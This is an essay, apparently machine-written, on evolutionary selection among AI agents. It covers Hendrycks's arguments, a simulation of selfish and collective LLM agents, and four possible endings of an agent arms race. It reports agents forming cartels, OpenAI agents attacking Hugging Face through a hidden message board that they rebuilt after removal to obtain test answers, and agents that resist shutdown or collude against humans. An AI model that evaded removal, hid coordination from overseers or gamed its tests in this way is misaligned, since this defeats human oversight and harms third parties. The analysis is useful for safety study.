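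Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. The people who select agents are under competitive pressure, so they often choose what keeps them in business over what is safest. If one developer's restraint makes its agents less competitive, others can still sell aggressive ones. A company may also depend on an agent too heavily to withdraw it.

The comparison with airlines is reassuring about agents that harm their own users, but less so about agents that harm rivals. Passengers choose a safe airline because they will be on the plane, whereas the owner of an aggressive agent gets the benefit while someone else loses the files.

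Recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic faced strong competitors but still selected for restraint when it dropped the training it blamed for Claude forming cartels. However, its next model partly returned to the earlier behaviour.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for one case. If AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves, as feral animals breed without a breeder, blind selection could return and produce agents that resist being switched off. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think, very intelligent systems might plan their own development instead.

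### What happens when users copy whoever does best?

Hendrycks's reply depends on how people choose their agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copied others with better results. Each user had a collective or selfish agent running on one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini). Collective agents had instructions to put the group's welfare first, and selfish agents to put their own first.

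The models wrote strategies in words and turned them into programs, which then made every move in games of twenty rounds. After each round, each program received the number of players that had cooperated but not their identities.

In each generation, the agents played in groups of 4 or, in a separate experiment, 64. Each user then compared scores with another user picked at random, and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of copying was:

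1 / (1 + e^(own score − other's score))

A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and one ahead by 0.1 about 52.5% of the time. This pressure is mild, but each simulation ran for 2,000 generations. A small rate of random change kept any type from disappearing permanently. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare ranges from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

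| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good: contributions double and everyone shares them | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk: everyone benefits if at least half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common stock: a resource regrows if agents leave enough of it | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

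Selfish agents took over in large groups partly because each agent had less effect on its own reward. An agent that contributes one unit to the public good gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues suggest another reason. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which do so well together that other users copy them. If half of all users had collective agents, a given agent's three partners in a group of four would all be collective one time in eight. In a group of 64, all 63 partners would be collective about one time in nine quintillion.

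Small groups helped less in the shared-risk game because only half the members needed to contribute. Collective agents tended to contribute more often than necessary, so a selfish agent could hold back without endangering the benefit.

The choice of model mattered as well as the attitude. In the common-stock game with groups of four, 43% of users ended up with collective Gemini agents and 41% with selfish ones, yet welfare was 91%. In these small groups, even Gemini's selfish agents took little enough to keep the stock healthy. This gives Boudry and Friederich some support, since a developer might build in restraint that remains even when a user tells the agent to be selfish. The result didn't hold in large groups, where even groups made up entirely of collective Gemini agents did poorly.

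The results support Hendrycks's rejoinder only if real users choose much as the simulated ones did. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and the effort of switching, and no developer or regulator withdrew a harmful agent. The agents could not talk, recognise each other or attack, so the selfish ones exploited their partners without fighting them.

### Which groups survive removal?

People also select agents when they shut them down. Anderson argues that any process that removes rogue groups of agents will favour those with the most persistent goals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it, but the agents eventually set it up again.

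An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose there are 100 rogue groups, of which ten have a 90% chance of re-forming after each removal and the rest have a 30% chance. After three rounds of removal, about seven of the persistent groups and two of the others remain, so the persistent groups' share has risen from 10% to 75% even though their number has fallen. Removal backfires only if the survivors then grow or other agents copy them.

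Anderson also expects the survivors to be more covert and more ambitious. Covertness seems likely if people remove the agents they can see. Ambition is less certain, because a group can persistently pursue a small goal, and the OpenAI agents were only trying to get the answers to their tests. Anderson calls the incident mixed evidence. The incident also involved only one group that came back, and evidence of selection would require comparing many groups.

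### Four endings

These arguments and the earlier experiments suggest different conditions for each ending.

| Ending | Conditions | Example on a small scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stable balance | Defeat costs those who choose the agents more than a win is worth, and agents that back down get another chance | The mix of 20% hawks and 80% doves |
| Endless cycling | Every strategy has a counter, and agents drop defences they don't currently need | Paper, scissors and stone in Core War |
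| One dominant agent or coalition | One side's lead grows faster than others can copy it or join forces | The unbeatable program that ended the game Darwin |
| Ruin of the shared system | Agents do damage faster than the system recovers, and nobody can limit their use | An overused stock that never regrows |

A simple convention can lead to a more peaceful balance than the hawk-dove mix. In what biologists call the bourgeois strategy, an agent fights for a resource it already holds and otherwise backs down. With V at 2 and C at 10, agents that all follow this strategy never fight and average a payoff of 1. A hawk among them averages −1, because half the time it attacks an agent that fights back.

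On a server, the rule might be that whichever job started first keeps its memory. This works only if the agents agree on which job started first. Any balance can also shift when a new model makes attack or defence more likely to succeed, much as a species can lose or regain an advantage over its enemies.

Cycling occurs when no strategy is safe from all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that rock-paper-scissors has no evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that resists any small group of newcomers once nearly everyone uses it. If everyone plays the three moves equally often, a newcomer that always plays rock does as well as the rest, so rock can become more common, which then gives paper an advantage.

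Defences could go through similar cycles, as they do in nature, if owners remove guard scripts once attacks become rare. Keeping old defences should help, but agents would have to use resources to run them.

The race would end if one agent became so dominant that it had no serious rival. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a powerful AI that would try to take over the world in order to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks replies that an agent with such an obsession would do badly against rivals without it. That reply works if the rivals are of similar strength, but not if one system improves so quickly that nobody can catch up, a scenario that Boudry and Friederich also take from Bostrom.

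Weaker agents could join forces against a strong one. Hendrycks proposes a coalition of AI systems and people, called an "AI Leviathan" after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for a power that keeps order. It can work only while no agent is stronger than all the others combined. If one agent has 40% of the total strength and three others have 20% each, all three must join to be stronger than it. Each would prefer to let the others fight, and the results for groups of 64 suggest that this problem gets worse as a coalition grows. Hendrycks adds that the coalition might collude against humans.

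An arms race can end in ruin even if no agent dominates or attacks the others. Hendrycks compares this to overfishing, where every fisher gains from a bigger catch although none wants the fish to disappear. Giving each agent the right goal for its own user wouldn't prevent such an outcome, because the harm comes from the agents' combined actions.

The common-stock game has a clear threshold for ruin. A restrained agent takes half as much as a greedy one. If a share *c* of the agents show restraint, a fraction *c*/2 of the stock is left after a round, and regrowth can at most triple it. The next round's stock is therefore at most:

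current stock × 3*c*/2

If two thirds of the agents or fewer show restraint in every round, the stock shrinks toward zero. It falls to 21% of its original level after four rounds if half of them are restrained, but settles at 62.5% if 80% are. If every agent is greedy in the first round, the stock runs out and never recovers.

Ruin also hurts the agents' owners, so they may have a reason to accept common limits before it happens. This is plausible when a few owners share a machine and can see the damage, but less likely when thousands of owners each contribute a little. Willis and colleagues cite a real case in which AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, accidentally overloaded and took down some small code-hosting sites. An administrator can usually restart an overloaded server, but a site run by volunteers may not come back if its maintainers give up.
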